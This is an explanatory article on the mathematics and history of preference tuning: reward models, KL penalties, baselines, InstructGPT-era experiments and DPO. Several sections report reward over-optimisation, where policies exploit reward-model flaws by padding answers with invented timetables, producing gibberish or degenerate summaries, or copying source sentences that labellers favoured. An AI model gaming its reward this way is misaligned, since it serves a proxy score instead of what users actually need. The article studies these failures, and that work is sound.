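# Relative preferences, absolute rewards and the reference model in language-model training

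## Rewards, comparisons and the KL penalty

Preference tuning is a late stage of language-model training in which developers adjust the model so that people like its answers better. By then the model has learned to predict text and usually to imitate sample answers. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model repeatedly answers prompts, each answer gets a score, and an optimiser changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Most versions also penalise the model for drifting from a frozen copy of itself. The same process trains models to solve mathematics problems and write programs, with an automatic check replacing the score learned from people.

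People can judge answers by comparing them or by grading them. A comparison ranks two answers to the same prompt but doesn't show whether either is good. It provides a relative signal, which is information about how a response compares with other responses to the same prompt. A grade rates one answer on a scale that doesn't depend on the model's other answers, and a score with that property is an absolute reward.

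### Policies and reward models

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of the whole response y, written π(y|x), is the product of its token probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions is called a policy, and here the policy is the language model in training. The reference model, whose probabilities are written π_ref(y|x), is a frozen copy of the language model, usually as it stood when this stage of training began.

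The score often comes from a second network, the reward model. In the usual design, described in Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, engineers add a small layer to a language model, which maps the model's final internal state to a single number, r(x, y). To collect training data, they sample two answers to each prompt and have a person pick the better one.

Raters compare pairs of answers, even though the optimiser needs a number, mostly because people find comparing easier than scoring. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) observes that a rater may have no idea whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two answers is more accurate. Lambert makes the same point in *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject, using two short poems about an optimistic goldfish written by two different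 chatbots. Hardly anyone could grade such a poem out of ten and give it the same grade a week later, but picking a favourite takes only a few seconds.

### From comparisons to scores

Something has to connect the pairs to the number, and in most of this work it is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Under this model every response has a hidden score, and the chance that a judge prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between the two:

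P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73 and a gap of 2 about 0.88. Engineers train the reward model by adjusting its parameters to make the judges' recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, they minimise the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). This loss is about 0.13 when the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 when it scores it 2 lower.

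The Bradley–Terry model fits human judgement only roughly. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that it began as a way of rating players from their matches, and that its success in turning pairs of answers into rewards still needs explaining. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) reviews statistical work showing that the fitting procedure recovers the true scores, but this guarantee holds only if judges' choices follow the model.

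A single set of scores often cannot represent people's preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two kinds of failure. First, preferences can be circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A, when different qualities decide different comparisons. No set of scores can reproduce such a circle. Second, judges disagree. If 60% of them like short answers and 40% like long ones, the reward model learns a gap of about 0.4 in favour of short answers, which describes a mild preference that perhaps nobody holds. According to a result the paper cites, pairwise comparisons alone cannot reveal the two groups; annotators would have to rank three or more responses at once.

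### Comparisons leave the zero point open

Take any reward function r and add to it an amount c(x) that may differ from prompt to prompt but is the same for every response to a given prompt. The difference between two responses becomes

(r(x, A) + c(x)) − (r(x, B) + c(x)) = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

Adding the same amount to both scores in a comparison leaves its probability unchanged, because the amount cancels. Scores of 0 and 1 predict the same choices as scores of 10 and 11, or −500 and −499, so these pairs can't be distinguished using comparisons alone, however many are collected or how carefully.

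Comparisons do fix the size of the gaps between scores. Doubling every score would turn a predicted 73% preference into an 88% one, and enough data would reveal the change. But comparisons don't fix the overall level of the scores, which can shift by a different amount for each prompt. Four dreadful answers to one question and four excellent answers to another can therefore get identical scores. In practice, training sets some level, if only by accident of initialisation, and engineers often adjust it deliberately. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) mentions earlier work that shifts the rewards so that they average zero on each prompt.

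Once trained, the reward model scores each response on its own, so its output is still not relative in the sense used here. The zero point of its scale remains arbitrary.

### The penalised objective

Maximising only the reward model's score tends to go badly, because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to what its judges saw. According to Rafailov and colleagues, holding the policy near the reference model keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

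The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The log-ratio for one response, log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), is positive when the policy makes the response more likely than the reference model does. The KL divergence is the average of this log-ratio over responses that the policy itself produces. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two models assign identical probabilities. It is easy to estimate with the method Lambert gives in *Lecture 10*, which is to sample text from the policy, add up the log-probabilities of its tokens under each model, and subtract the reference model's total from the policy's.

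The penalised objective is then

J(π) = average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where β sets the price of drift. The policy that maximises it has an exact formula. For a single prompt, define

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Z(x), the partition function, is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. To see that this policy is the best one, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

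r(x, y) = β · log(π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x).

Now put this expression into the objective in place of the reward. The terms in log π_ref cancel, and what is left is

J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is optimal when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π_opt. Zhao derives the same result by setting a derivative to zero under the constraint that probabilities sum to one.

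The formula is much older than language models. Physicists call it the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that Todorov and Kappen derived versions of it in control theory in the 2000s, and that language-model researchers later "largely rediscovered" it.

For example, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under the reference model and rewards 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1 the weights are 0.5 · 1 = 0.5, 0.3 · 2.718 = 0.815 and 0.2 · 7.389 = 1.478. Dividing each by their sum, Z = 2.793, gives probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. Other values of β give the following.

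| β | First response | Second response | Third response | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | under 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 2.00 | 1.61 |

At β = 10 the policy barely moves from the reference model. At β = 0.1 it puts almost all the probability on the third response, which the reference model produces only one time in five. At β = 1 the best policy lies between staying with the reference model and always giving the third response. Staying with the reference model scores 0.70 on the objective. Always giving the third response earns a reward of 2, but subtracting the divergence of 1.61 leaves 0.39. The optimal policy has an expected reward of 1.35 and a divergence of 0.32, so it scores 1.03.

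Adding 10 to every reward changes none of the probabilities. At β = 1, it multiplies each weight by exp(10), about 22,026, and Z by the same factor, from 2.793 to roughly 61,500. The factor cancels in the division, so the optimum is still 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that two reward functions produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. Comparisons cannot determine that difference, but the optimal policy doesn't depend on it, which is a good part of why training on comparisons works at all.

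The formula multiplies everything by the reference probability, so a response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward. Neural networks rarely assign an exact zero, but a long response can have a probability so small that in practice the policy will never sample it.

### Policy gradients and baselines

Computing π_opt by listing every response is infeasible, because Z(x) is a sum over all texts of every length, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10^100 possible texts of twenty tokens alone. For comparison data, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) avoids computing this sum because Z(x) cancels in its loss. The more general approach is to sample a few responses and improve the policy a little at a time.

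The tool for this is the policy gradient. Write θ for the policy's parameters and ∇ for the direction in parameter space that increases a quantity fastest. The average reward is the sum of π(y|x) · r(x, y) over all responses, so its gradient is the sum of r(x, y) · ∇π(y|x). Because ∇π equals π · ∇log π, this is the same as

∇(average reward) = average of r(x, y) · ∇log π(y|x),

with the average taken over the policy's own responses. That can be estimated from samples. The program draws a response, scores it, and moves the parameters in the direction that makes the response more likely, by an amount proportional to the score. To include the penalty, the standard recipe subtracts β times the log-ratio from the score beforehand.

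The trouble is noise. If all rewards are positive, every sampled response gets a push upward, the bad ones included, and only over many samples do the larger pushes on the good ones win out. The remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the reward first. The difference r − b is the advantage. Subtracting b leaves the average update as it was, because the term it adds is

average of b · ∇log π(y|x) = b · (sum of ∇π(y|x)) = b · ∇(1) = 0.

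The probabilities sum to one however the parameters change, so their gradients sum to zero.

The three responses show how much a baseline can reduce the noise in the updates. Suppose each response has one adjustable parameter, the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the parameters, and training starts from the reference model. With rewards of 10, 11 and 12 and no baseline, a single sample changes the parameter of the first response, the worst, in proportion to +5, −5.5 or −6, depending on whether the program draws the first, second or third response. Half the time, the sample pushes the worst response strongly upward. The average change is −0.35, which is in the right direction, but the standard deviation is 5.4. Subtracting the average reward of 10.7 makes the three possible changes −0.35, −0.15 and −0.65. Their average is still −0.35, but the standard deviation is only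 0.17, so reaching the same precision without the baseline would take nearly a thousand times as many samples.

The proof requires b to be independent of the response being evaluated. b may depend on the prompt, and on other responses to the prompt if the program draws them separately. If b depends on the response itself, it can't be moved outside the sum and the cancellation can fail, as *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines* (2017) explains. For example, if each response's own reward is used as its baseline, every update is zero.

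A natural baseline that meets the condition is the average reward of the *other* responses in a group sampled from the same prompt. Many programs instead use the average of the whole group, which violates the condition because it includes the response's own reward. Han and Hu (2026) show in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that with G responses, the only effect is to multiply the update by the fixed factor (G − 1)/G. A slightly larger step size offsets this. For example, if four responses have rewards 0, 1, 1 and 2, the last beats the average of the others by 4/3 and the average of the group by 1, which is three quarters as much. The same factor applies to the other three responses.

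Han and Hu also identify when the invariance fails. In large training systems, the responses often come from a slightly different policy than the one being updated, because the copy that generates text lags behind or computes its probabilities a little differently. Programs correct for this by weighting each sample by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities, and they usually clip or discard extreme ratios to reduce noise. After clipping, the weighted gradients no longer sum to zero, so adding a constant to all the rewards changes the average update. Subtracting the group average therefore changes the average update too, as well as reducing noise.

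### Over-optimisation

Training nearly always maximises a proxy reward, which stands in for something harder to measure. Over-optimisation occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Lambert distinguishes this measurable pattern from the looser complaint that too much RLHF makes a model worse to use.

Suppose a traveller asks which bus goes to the airport. The first of the three responses above declines to answer, the second names the right bus in one sentence, and the third names the right bus and adds a page of invented timetable. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2 because it learned from pairs in which the longer answer was usually the better one. Suppose their true worth to the traveller is 0, 1 and 0.2. The average true worth is 0.34 under the reference model. At β = 1 it rises to 0.40, mostly because the policy declines to answer less often. At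 β = 0.1 the policy gives the invented timetable almost every time, and the average true worth falls to 0.20. The average proxy score rises throughout, from 0.70 under the reference model to 1.35 at β = 1 and 2.00 at β = 0.1.

The reward model here correctly ranked the refusal last, and moderate optimisation benefited from that, but harder optimisation exploited the model's mistake. Zhao describes the general mechanism as a shift in distribution, because judges compared answers from an earlier policy and harder optimisation leads the new policy to produce more answers unlike any they compared. The KL penalty limits how far the policy can move from the reference model, but it doesn't identify *which* responses the reward model has wrong, and β = 1 works here only because of the numbers chosen. To measure the effect in real models, experimenters need a measure of each response's true worth.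 *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses a second, fixed reward model in place of human judges to provide one. Such a stand-in for what people want is called a gold reward.

### Label, reward and update

A comparison can enter this process at three points, and it pays to keep them apart.

The judge supplies a label, which can be relative, such as "A is better than B", or absolute, such as a grade out of ten, a thumbs-up or the verdict "correct".

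The reward is the number the program computes for a response. It is absolute if it does not depend on what else the policy produced for that prompt, and relative if it does, as when the score is the share of rival responses that the response beats. A Bradley–Terry reward model is trained on relative labels but outputs absolute rewards, with an arbitrary zero. A verifiable reward comes from a check, such as comparing an answer with the known solution or running tests on code. It is also absolute, but its zero is meaningful because it indicates that the answer was wrong.

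The update, or change to the policy, is relative when its effect on one response depends on the scores of other responses to the same prompt. This happens when the program subtracts the group's average score from each response's score. A mathematics model can therefore learn from right-or-wrong verdicts, without any preference data, and still have a relative update. People who call RLHF a method of learning from comparisons are describing its labels, while those who call it a method of maximising a score are describing its reward.

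The line between relative and absolute is less sharp for the update than for the other two. In the three-response case, the average update to each response's parameter equals the response's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average. This holds with any permissible baseline or none. The exact policy gradient therefore depends on how the responses' rewards compare, even when the code never compares them explicitly. It still depends on the size of the gaps between rewards. If the best and worst answers to one prompt differ in reward by 5 and those to another by 0.1, the first prompt moves the policy far more. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) discards much of the information about gap size, because it also divides by the group's standard deviation.

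## The first language models trained on human comparisons

Between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI researchers built three sets of models that made RLHF with a KL penalty standard practice. Some of the same researchers had already used human comparisons to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used the method to train GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to continue passages of fiction in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style and to summarise texts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) concentrated on summaries of Reddit posts and used models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) trained GPT-3 on the wide range of requests that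 OpenAI's customers typed in, and called the results InstructGPT.

All three teams used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that keeps each update small and uses a learned prediction of the reward, called a value function, as its baseline. A response's advantage was therefore measured against this prediction rather than the scores of other responses to the same prompt, and comparisons between responses entered these systems through the labels.

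### Choosing instead of grading

Ziegler and colleagues first asked labellers to rate each text from 1 to 10. A rating can carry more information than a choice between texts, but the ratings caused problems. Good labellers often ranked the texts similarly but used the scale differently, so the researchers had to normalise their scores. When most ratings were 7 or 8, a careless labeller could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. Ratings also drifted during training because labellers adjusted to whatever the changing policy was producing, which made a supposedly absolute rating partly relative.

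"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" switched from asking labellers for numerical scores to showing them four responses and asking for the best one. Showing four responses instead of two saves time because the labeller reads the prompt only once. Experiments on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

Choosing the best response was still hard. Two of the researchers picked the same response out of four about 62% of the time, while two hired labellers did so only 38% of the time on the cheerful continuations and 46% on the Reddit summaries. Guessing would give 25%. Stiennon and colleagues moved to pairs, trained their labellers closely and answered their questions in a shared chat room. These labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also recorded their confidence on a nine-point scale, but the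 training loss used only which summary they preferred. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank four to nine responses, so reading a prompt once produced between 6 and 36 pairs.

Ziegler and colleagues give no figures for the failure of their grades. More recent work has tested ratings against comparisons, with mixed results. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators judge the same translations in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations side by side, and saying which of two was better. The same three people judged each translation under every method. The researchers converted all the results into verdicts of better, worse or equal, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete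 agreement.

| Method | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Errors marked in one translation | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Choice between two translations | 0.238 | 0.240 |
| Errors marked in two translations side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 |

A plain choice between two translations, the method closest to RLHF labelling, hardly improved agreement. Careful marking with both translations in view improved it more. Song and colleagues suggest that a plain choice makes people weigh accuracy, style and everything else at once, and that each person weighs them differently. Its clearer advantage was that it cost about a third less, by their estimate. But the study doesn't show how a bare grade out of ten would have fared, because its one-at-a-time condition was itself a detailed procedure.

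Comparisons do better than bare ratings in studies that test both. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators judging aesthetic quality followed the group's ranking more closely when they compared items than when they rated them. They also used the rating scale very differently. One annotator's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of scores at the extremes, 1 or 5, ranged from 10% to 81%. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight participants judging image captions were quicker and more consistent when comparing than when rating. However, three annotators in *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in conversation, agreed on only 58% of their pairwise choices and on 75% of a separate two-valued measure. The two measures may have asked about different things, so this is weak evidence for ratings, but it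 shows that people can disagree badly over pairs. The case for comparisons is strongest where raters agree on the order of items but use the scale differently.

### One score, with its zero put back

To turn a best-of-four choice into scores, Ziegler and colleagues extended the Bradley–Terry formula to several options:

P(response b is best) = exp(r(x, y_b)) / (sum of exp(r(x, y_i)) over the four responses).

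With two responses this reduces to the logistic function of the difference. Ouyang and colleagues split each ranking into all its pairs. When they shuffled the pairs into one large dataset, the reward model overfit after a single pass because each response appeared in several pairs. They therefore kept all the pairs from a prompt together and averaged their losses. Averaging also kept a ranking of nine responses, which has six times as many pairs as a ranking of four, from counting six times as much.

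A reward model trained on comparisons gives each response a score, but the scores have no fixed zero, so all three teams chose a zero point. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the scores so that the reference model's responses had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the summaries written by the Reddit posters averaged 0, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with answers written by their labellers.

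Shifting all the rewards by a constant doesn't change the optimal policy, so the reasons for doing it were practical. In some runs, Ziegler and colleagues retrained the reward model 19 times while the policy was learning, each time with a new random final layer, and normalising kept the scale consistent. They also gave a fixed reward of −1 to any continuation without a full stop in the required place. This works as a penalty only if ordinary continuations score near 0. If they had averaged −5, a reward of −1 would have encouraged the policy to leave out the full stop.

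Setting the reward's variance has a larger effect than setting its mean. The optimal policy depends on the reward divided by β, so halving every reward has the same effect as doubling β. A β from one of these papers therefore can't be reused in another without accounting for the scale of the rewards.

Shifting every score by the same amount also doesn't determine how scores compare between prompts. Stiennon and colleagues used their reward model to check that the human summaries they had filtered out of the dataset were worse than the ones they kept. The filtered-out summaries scored more than 0.5 lower on average, which they interpreted as being about 1.6 times less likely to be preferred. But the two groups summarised different posts, and comparisons between summaries of the same post don't determine the overall level of that post's scores.

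### What the penalty was for

All three teams subtracted a penalty, β times the log-ratio, from the reward model's score. Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons. The penalty keeps the policy's output varied, as an entropy bonus would (entropy measures how spread out a distribution is). It also keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. In the style tasks, it was part of the task's definition, because labellers judged only style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Stiennon and colleagues repeated the first two reasons, and Ouyang and colleagues said they wanted to reduce over-optimisation of the reward model.

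Splitting the penalty into its parts shows how the first reason differs from the others:

−β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · (entropy of π) + β · (average of log π_ref(y|x)).

The first term rewards variety, and the second, which an entropy bonus leaves out, rewards text to which the reference model assigns high probability. Ziegler and colleagues tested the difference, using a sentiment classifier for Amazon reviews as the reward. With no penalty, the policy wrote strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". With only an entropy bonus, it wrote different gibberish. Both policies averaged about +8 on the classifier's scale, which corresponds to 99.97% certainty that the text is positive. Since rewarding variety alone did not prevent gibberish, the second term was evidently the main reason the full penalty kept the text readable.

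### Steering β toward a target

A fixed β sets the price of drift and leaves the amount to training. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose the divergence they wanted and let a controller adjust β after each batch:

error = (current KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

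new β = old β · (1 + 0.1 · error).

Suppose the target is 10 and the current divergence is 15. The error is 0.5, which the limit reduces to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. If the divergence is 9, the error is −0.1 and β falls by 1%. Even at the maximum rate of 2% per update, β takes about 35 updates to double, so a single noisy measurement changes it only slightly.

The target KL divergences from the reference model were 10 nats (units based on natural logarithms) for cheerful continuations and 6 for descriptive ones. At 10 nats, the policy's typical response is about 22,000 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model. This is a large change for continuations of at most 24 tokens, yet with only 5,000 human choices these policies beat the original model in at least 86% of comparisons on both tasks.

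### The sign-flip bug

One night a change to the code of Ziegler and colleagues flipped the sign of the reward. That would usually produce incoherent text, they explain, but the same bug flipped the sign of the KL penalty as well, and the net result was a model that sought negative sentiment while the penalty still held it to natural language. In effect the optimum became

π_ref(y|x) · exp(−r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

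which is the usual formula with the reward reversed and the reference model intact. The instructions had told labellers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. The policy soon produced nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep and discovered it only when training had finished. They suggested afterwards that any labeller should be able to halt a run, much as workers at Toyota can stop the assembly line by pulling a cord.

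The output was fluent, and about as bad as text could be under the labelling instructions. The penalty measures only how probable a text is under the reference model, and a model trained on a great deal of web text and fiction assigns a reasonable probability to readable explicit prose. The penalty therefore kept the output fluent, as it would have whether the training aim was good or terrible. Arguably this made the bug worse, since gibberish would have been harmless.

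Labels can also give a policy the wrong aim, even when the code has no bug. In the summarisation tasks of Ziegler and colleagues, the reward model learned its labels well enough, but the labels measured the wrong thing. The policy learned to copy whole sentences, which it did 71% of the time from Reddit posts and 98% of the time from news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones by 96% to 4% on Reddit and 84% to 16% on news, though they liked the first three sentences of the source text even more. The researchers had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had said nothing about copying, and they suspected that some labellers were checking for copied text because it was quick.

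### More optimisation, worse summaries

Stiennon and colleagues took more care over labels and got better summaries. Labellers preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the original posters' summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries. To test how far they could optimise a policy against a reward model, the team used an earlier version of theirs to train a series of policies with weaker and weaker KL penalties. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones.

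At first the labellers liked the summaries more, as the reward model predicted. With further optimisation their preference fell behind the prediction and then dropped, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' judgements. One policy, which had drifted 250 nats from the reference model, began its summary of a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics with "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", and ended many others in "pls halp". The summaries still gave the gist of the posts. Because the curve comes from human judges, it is unusually direct evidence of over-optimisation. Human judgements are expensive, so later experimenters used a gold reward to trace such curves in more detail.

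The runs also show that β is a poor predictor of how far the policy moves from the reference model. With the same reward model and starting point, lowering β from 0.10 to 0.07 raised the final divergence from 3.8 to 9.4 nats, and lowering it to 0.05 raised it to 19.0. That distance, in turn, only loosely predicts damage to the summaries. Stiennon and colleagues compared PPO with a method that needs no training, which samples many summaries from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest score. For the same average reward, labellers found the two about equally good, although the PPO policy had moved further from the reference model, so some of the divergence that the term penalizes seems to be harmless.

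### InstructGPT's search for β

Ouyang and colleagues trained policies at a range of values of the penalty coefficient β and had people rate the results from 1 to 7. Both β = 0 and β = 2 gave poor results, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. Too small a penalty let the policy exploit the reward model, while too large a penalty kept it close to a reference model that people liked less. The researchers chose β using absolute ratings, but these needed far less precision than training labels because each model's rating was averaged over many responses.

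InstructGPT's training had lowered its scores on some standard tests, including the reading-comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP. The researchers tried strengthening the penalty by raising β, with the original GPT-3 as the reference model. Even at β = 2, a hundred times the default, the scores were still down, and the reward had dropped considerably. Mixing in some ordinary next-token training on the original data largely restored the scores. One likely reason the penalty failed is that the KL divergence is measured only on the policy's own responses to the training prompts, so it barely captures changes in abilities those prompts rarely call on.

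### The penalty as Bayesian inference

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret training with the penalty as Bayesian inference, whereas people often see the penalty as a way to keep the policy from over-optimizing a reward they don't fully trust. Bayesian inference starts from a prior, which is a probability for each possibility before the evidence comes in. It multiplies each probability by a factor for how well that possibility fits the evidence, then rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior. The optimal policy has exactly this form, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r(x, y) / β) as the factor for the evidence, and division by Z(x) as the rescaling.

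In the airport example, the reference model gives the third response a probability of 0.2 and the first 0.5, so the prior odds of the third against the first are 0.4 to 1. The third response's reward is higher by 2, and at β = 1 this evidence multiplies the odds by exp(2), about 7.4. The posterior odds are therefore about 3 to 1, which matches the probabilities of 0.53 and 0.18. Training then moves the policy toward this posterior by reducing the KL divergence between them, a procedure statisticians call variational inference.

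Korbak and colleagues show that the leash is needed even with a perfect reward, contrary to what the metaphor suggests. However accurate the reward and thorough the search, maximising reward alone puts all the probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several if they tie. A model asked for stories would write the same story every time. On the Bayesian reading, even a perfect reward is only evidence about which texts are better, and the prior keeps the probability spread over many texts. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that one might want only the best answer for translation or summarisation, but reply that the full distribution remains useful there, for instance as a measure of the model's uncertainty.

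Under the Bayesian reading, choosing a target distribution and reaching it are separate problems. Training can fail because the target is wrong, as it was with the flipped sign, or because the optimiser doesn't reach it. Ziegler and colleagues had measured the second kind of failure. With the review classifier as the reward, they could estimate the optimal policy by sampling many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them. PPO was still well short of that policy after two million training continuations, and more training closed most of the gap. Other methods can also be used to reach the target, such as filtering a model's output as it is generated or, as in Direct Preference Optimization, fitting the policy to comparisons without a reward model.

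Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for tuning language models. They point out that maximising reward without the divergence leads to collapse, while a related method that minimises a different divergence, and isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, works about as well. This supports the view that the divergence matters. But both descriptions of the penalised objective lead to the same optimum, so the dispute is mostly about which is more useful for designing new methods.

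They concede that their account doesn't explain why reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence in RLHF experiments, and that it gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β. InstructGPT's best values of β, such as 0.02, illustrate the second problem. Under the Bradley–Terry model, exp(r(x, A) − r(x, B)) is the odds that a labeller prefers A to B, so at β = 1 the optimal policy multiplies the prior odds by the labeller's odds once. At β = 0.02 it multiplies them by the labeller's odds raised to the fiftieth power, as though fifty independent labellers had given the same evidence. A 60% preference, or odds of 1.5 to 1, becomes a factor of about 640 million. Bayes' rule gives no reason to count one piece of evidence fifty times. Ouyang and colleagues chose such values because people rated the resulting models highest.

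## Direct Preference Optimization

Rafailov and colleagues introduced Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) in 2023. It replaces the two stages of OpenAI's early systems with one, which fits the policy directly to people's comparisons. DPO has no separate reward model, and the policy doesn't have to generate text during training.

### Deriving the loss

The derivation begins with the optimal policy under the penalised objective, solved for the reward:

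r(x, y) = β · log(π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x).

DPO reverses the RLHF step of deriving a policy from a reward. Every policy is optimal for some reward, so DPO can use the policy's own probabilities in place of a reward model.

Write y_c for the response that a judge chose and y_r for the one the judge rejected. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between their rewards:

r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) = [β · log(π_opt(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)) + β · log Z(x)] − [β · log(π_opt(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)) + β · log Z(x)].

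Both responses answer the same prompt, so β · log Z(x) appears in both brackets and cancels. What remains is β times the difference between two log-ratios, and a program can compute each log-ratio by running the two models over the text. Putting the difference into the logistic function, and the policy in training in place of π_opt, gives the DPO loss for one pair:

loss = −log σ(β · [log(π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)) − log(π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x))]).

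This is the ordinary reward-model loss with the reward model's score replaced by β times the log-ratio, which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward.

The cancellation gives DPO a mathematical reason for using pairs, on top of the practical one that people find comparing easier than grading. With a single response and its score, training would have to match the score to the log-ratio term plus β · log Z(x), and Z(x) is infeasible to compute. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, arrange training losses by how much each requires of the reward. Matching rewards one at a time requires Z(x). Matching the difference between two rewards doesn't, but it still requires numerical rewards. DPO requires only a record of which response won. (Quantile Reward Policy Optimization, a later method, gets round the problem and learns from single scores.)

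Using log-ratios as rewards doesn't restrict which preferences DPO can represent, as long as they follow the Bradley–Terry model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward function can be put in log-ratio form by shifting it by a constant for each prompt. In the airport example, the rewards were 0, 1 and 2, and at β = 1 the log of Z was 1.03. The optimal policy's log-ratios are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, which are the rewards lowered by 1.03. Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the rewards, and DPO sets it by requiring the policy's probabilities to sum to one.

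The reference model enters through the log-ratios, and the DPO loss has no separate KL penalty. β sets how large a change in relative probability corresponds to a given strength of preference. If judges prefer one response over another 73% of the time, the implicit rewards should differ by 1. This requires multiplying the reference model's odds of the preferred response over the other by 2.7 at β = 1, and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

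### The gradient and its weight

The gradient shows what one pair does to the policy. Gradient descent moves the parameters in the direction

β · w · [∇log π(y_c|x) − ∇log π(y_r|x)],

where w = σ(implicit reward of y_r − implicit reward of y_c). The bracket pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down. The weight w is the probability that the policy's implicit rewards currently give to the wrong outcome. It starts at 0.5 for every pair, because the policy and the reference model are identical and all the log-ratios are zero. It approaches 1 when the implicit rewards strongly favour the rejected response, and approaches 0 once they clearly favour the chosen one.

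A smaller β keeps the weight w high for longer. At β = 1, w falls to 0.1 when the chosen response's log-ratio exceeds the rejected one's by 2.2, while at β = 0.1 the gap must reach 22. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version of the method without the weight could make the model degenerate.

In the first experiments on Reddit summarisation, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. Human judges who compared the two methods' summaries chose DPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, DPO beat the human-written summaries 36% of the time and PPO 26%. These models had at most 6 billion parameters, and the researchers had barely tuned DPO's settings. DPO was also much simpler to run than PPO, which probably contributed as much to its popularity as the win rates did.

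### Two very different policies with the same loss

Suppose β = 0.1, and training has given the chosen response a log-ratio of +1 and the rejected one −1. The difference is 2, so the loss is −log σ(0.2), or about 0.598. If the log-ratios are instead −4 and −6, the difference and the loss are the same. But the policy produces the chosen response 2.7 times as often as the reference model does in the first case, and about one fifty-fifth as often in the second. The weight w is also the same in both cases, so the loss does not push the second policy back toward the first.

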